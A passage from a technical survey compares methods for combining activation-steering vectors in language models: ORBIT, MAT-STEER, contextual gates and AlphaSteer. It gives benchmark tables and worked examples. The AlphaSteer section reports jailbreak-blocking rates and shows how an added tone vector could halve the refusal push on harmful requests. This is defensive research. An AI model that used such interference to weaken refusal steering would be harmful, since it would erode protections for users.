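| Llama 2 7B, −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3 8B, −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B, +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In Llama, most of the gain comes from setting levels, and orthogonalising adds little. The gain shrinks to 15–18% when a language model judges written answers. In Qwen, plain addition keeps the wider range in one of the two conditions. The researchers chose the strength limits for each vector alone, not for pairs, so these were fair tests of new combinations.

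Warmth and sycophancy remained entangled. The researchers report all four conditions for this pair, as the percentage of two-option questions that Llama 2 answered in line with each trait:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy reduced | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth increased | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, if the effects add | 45.5 | 31.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
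| Both, levels set together | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Under plain addition, the model loses warmth almost entirely as a side effect of reducing sycophancy; the interaction is only −1. The new method recovers 13 points of warmth, but the model is still much less warm than without steering. The researchers suspect that some training examples show both traits, and they found almost no examples in the region for warm, non-sycophantic text.

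The cause of the recovery is also unclear. An orthogonalised version of plain addition scored 42.0 for warmth, while ordinary plain addition scored 30.0, although the procedure as described should make the two identical. Some undescribed difference between the runs may therefore explain most of the gain.

### Rotating the activation

*ORBIT* turns activations instead of lengthening them. For each trait, it starts with a plane containing the difference-in-means direction and the main remaining direction in which the paired examples differ. It merges these planes into one subspace, then does the following at each token:

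1. Measure how far the activation points along each trait's direction. Traits with a positive value need no correction.
2. Add the directions of the other traits, weighting each by how negative its value is, to get a target direction.
3. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace towards the target, keeping its length.
4. Leave the part outside the subspace unchanged.

The rotation happens before attention and before the MLP in every layer. Suppose the trait directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation's component in their subspace is (−3, −4). The target direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the rotation turns this component into (3, 4), which points towards both traits.

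The rotation prevents a long vector from dominating and keeps the total length fixed, but it can itself cause interference. If the activation starts at (3, −4), only the second trait needs correction, so the target direction is (0, 1). Rotating the activation to that direction gives (0, 5), which reduces the first trait's component from 3 to 0.

Overlap between directions also remains a problem. If both traits need equal correction, the target's cosine similarity with each direction is 0.71 when the two directions are orthogonal, but only 0.52 when their similarity to each other is −0.45, as it is for the concise and expert tones. For that pair, conciseness rose from 5.75 to 6.38 out of 10 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69. Empathy and sycophancy rose more, from 6.75 to 8.75 and from 1.94 to 3.44 respectively.

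The main experiments in *ORBIT* tested every pair and triple of five tones, and of five personality traits, in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The baselines were plain addition and K-Steering, which follows the gradients of a trained classifier. For pairs of personality traits, average scores were about 1.7 without steering, 1.7 to 2.5 with plain addition and 3.4 to 4.0 with *ORBIT*, which kept coherence near 90. For three tones, plain addition did slightly better than *ORBIT* in two of the three models. In a separate test of four and then all five tones in the larger Llama model, *ORBIT* scored higher than both baselines but was somewhat less coherent than plain addition.

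Most of the gain comes from an optional "boost", which adds another vector after the rotation. In a test on pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost. With the boost, the activation no longer keeps exactly the same length.

The developers normally tune the boost for each combination. With one default setting for all pairs in Qwen, the method still scored 3.40 with a coherence of 88.5, while plain addition at its default setting produced mostly incoherent text. So the method can work on pairs it wasn't tuned for, at least in that model. But it did no better than plain addition when another group combined languages with behaviours in nine models (48.2 out of 100, compared with 49.6).

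### Gates that choose where to steer

A gate adjusts a vector's strength to the activation at each token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced a gated method called MAT-STEER. It learns a vector θ and a gate G for each trait:

h′ = h + G₁(h)θ₁ + G₂(h)θ₂ + …

Each gate computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The method then rescales the result to the activation's original length.

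The training data consists of good and bad examples of each trait, such as truthful and untruthful answers. Training makes the steered activations for bad examples resemble those for good ones, with three penalties:

- **Preservation:** gates should stay near 0 on examples that are already good.
- **Sparsity:** few gates should open on any bad example.
- **Orthogonality:** the squared cosine similarity between each pair of vectors should be small.

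The gates appear to distinguish between traits. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic text and 0.08 on harmless text, while the other gates averaged 0.14 and 0.12.

Nguyen and colleagues combined truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their baselines included prompting, fine-tuning and four earlier steering methods. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

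| Benchmark | Unsteered | Best earlier steering method | MAT-STEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49.9% | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| Toxicity | 48.1% | 54.7% | 57.6% |
| Bias | 51.8% | 58.1% | 60.3% |

Removing the preservation penalty lowered truthfulness accuracy by 4.6 points, while removing the orthogonality penalty lowered it by 2.3, so orthogonality isn't the main reason for the improvement. Nguyen and colleagues tested the trained vectors on a new task, but not in new combinations.

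Other groups have had less success with MAT-STEER. *ORBIT* tested it on personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised the average score for pairs only from 1.42 to 1.51. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* found it hard to tune, and the second trait often barely responded. Both groups were developing competing methods, so they may have put less effort into tuning MAT-STEER.

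The contextual gates keep each trait's difference-in-means direction fixed and train only its strength:

strength = w · h + b

Each trait has its own w and b at every layer, and the strength can be negative. Each trait's gates are first trained alone. For each combination, the gates are then trained together with all the vectors switched on, so that the model assigns higher probability to example replies. The language model itself doesn't change.

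The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and 126 language-behaviour pairs. The scores combine success on each attribute with relevance, except for some safety behaviours, whose scores omit relevance.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
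| Plain addition | 49.6 |

The joint gates also beat the other methods on 108 triples of a language, a style and a safety behaviour, and did less damage to general knowledge. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four tests was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with the joint gates for pairs and 41.6% with plain addition.

These are the strongest results for any of the methods, but the researchers trained the joint gates on every combination they tested. The separately trained gates come closest to a test on new combinations, and they did worse than prompting. On prompts in seven new languages, the joint gates scored 68, compared with 45 for plain addition and 79 for prompting. They can therefore handle unfamiliar prompts to some extent, but this result doesn't show whether they can handle unfamiliar combinations.

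### Leaving harmless requests unchanged

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a refusal intervention designed to do almost nothing on harmless requests. It multiplies the current activation h by a matrix Δ and adds the result, Δh, as the steering vector, instead of adding a fixed vector.

They collect activations on many harmless requests and find the directions in which these activations are close to zero, which together form an approximate null space. They restrict Δ to respond only to the part of an activation in this null space, so harmless requests produce almost no steering. They then fit Δ so that harmful requests produce the refusal vector r.

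For example, suppose two harmless requests have activations (3, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful one has (4, 2). A matrix that maps each activation to r times half its second number gives 0 for both harmless requests and r for the harmful one.

Sheng and colleagues tested three models with seven kinds of jailbreak. The usefulness score averages four benchmarks, which cover instruction-following, mathematics and false refusals.

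| Model | Attacks stopped: unsteered | Refusal vector | AlphaSteer | Usefulness: unsteered | Refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 100% | 92% | 67 | 29 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 78 | 20 | 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 64 | 2 | 62 |

Excluding the plain refusal vector, the best baseline in each model stopped 73% to 87% of attacks. AlphaSteer avoids most of the false refusals that a fixed refusal vector causes. However, it steers only one trait, and the reported experiments don't combine it with another vector.

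Combining AlphaSteer with another vector could undermine its protection for harmless requests, because its null space is computed from unsteered activations. If a tone vector adds (0, 1) before AlphaSteer acts, the harmless activation (3, 0) becomes (3, 1) and receives half the refusal vector. A tone vector of (0, −1) would instead halve the refusal push on the harmful request. Including tone-steered activations in the harmless data might prevent the refusal push on harmless requests, but AlphaSteer would then be fitted to that particular combination.

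### What the methods fix, and at what cost

The methods address different causes of interference, so some of them could work together.

| Cause | Methods that address it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Orthogonalising; MAT-STEER's orthogonality penalty | Side effects between related traits |
| Length | *ORBIT*'s rotation; MAT-STEER's rescaling | Competition between traits for one direction |
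| Dose | Strength limits; setting levels; jointly trained gates | Limits chosen for one vector may be too high for several |
| Context | MAT-STEER; contextual gates; AlphaSteer | Other vectors can change the activations that control the steering |

These methods need different amounts of data. *ORBIT* uses up to 150 pairs of contrasting examples per tone. In a test of written replies, MAT-STEER used 500 good and 500 bad responses for each quality. The contextual gating method uses 900 positive and 900 negative examples to find each direction, plus 80 examples to train and check its gates.

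The methods also differ in how much work it takes to add a vector. Setting levels together requires only a small new matrix calculation, while *ORBIT* requires a new subspace and usually a new boost. MAT-STEER and the joint gates require retraining. Training the gates for one pair took an average of 274 seconds on a high-end GPU, so training them for all 190 pairs of 20 vectors would take about 14 hours per model. The 1,140 triples would take at least three and a half days, even without searching for good training settings.

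Removing overlap between vectors can also weaken the traits they are meant to produce. For example, warmth and empathy may share friendly wording, and subtracting the shared part from one vector could weaken its trait. Nguyen and colleagues therefore discourage overlap without forbidding it.

A test of truthfulness, toxicity and bias in Llama-3.1-8B by the researchers behind *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* suggests that this caution is justified. The scores are the percentages of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer:

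| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Plain addition, no strength limits | 43.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Plain addition, with strength limits | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Levels set without orthogonalising | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Levels set with orthogonalising | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

Limiting the strengths prevented most of the damage, and setting levels produced the improvement. Orthogonalising slightly lowered all three scores.

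### Why interaction remains

All of these methods control what enters the residual stream, but even orthogonal vectors can interact because of how later layers respond to them. *ORBIT* corrects the activation again at every layer, but only inside its chosen subspace, so it doesn't correct any joint effects of the traits that attention and the MLP may have written into other directions.

The contextual gates provide some evidence of this. Their directions were nearly orthogonal, yet training the gates together raised the average score by 18 points over training them separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, joint training made the gates active together much more, and the share of cases in which their strengths had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. The gates seem to have learned to compensate for one another. Some of the improvement could also come from the extra training on each combination.

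Compensating for an interaction between steering vectors doesn't remove it. Suppose two orthogonal vectors have strengths p and q, and later layers turn these into trait levels of p − pq/2 and q − pq/2. A developer wants both traits at 0.5. Each vector alone brings its own trait to that level at strength 0.5, but when both are applied at that strength, each trait reaches only 0.375.

Joint training could bring each trait to its intended level of 0.5 by raising both strengths to 1, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But the interaction would grow from −0.125 to −0.5. If the developer then switched off one vector and left the other at strength 1, the remaining trait would rise to 1, twice the intended level.
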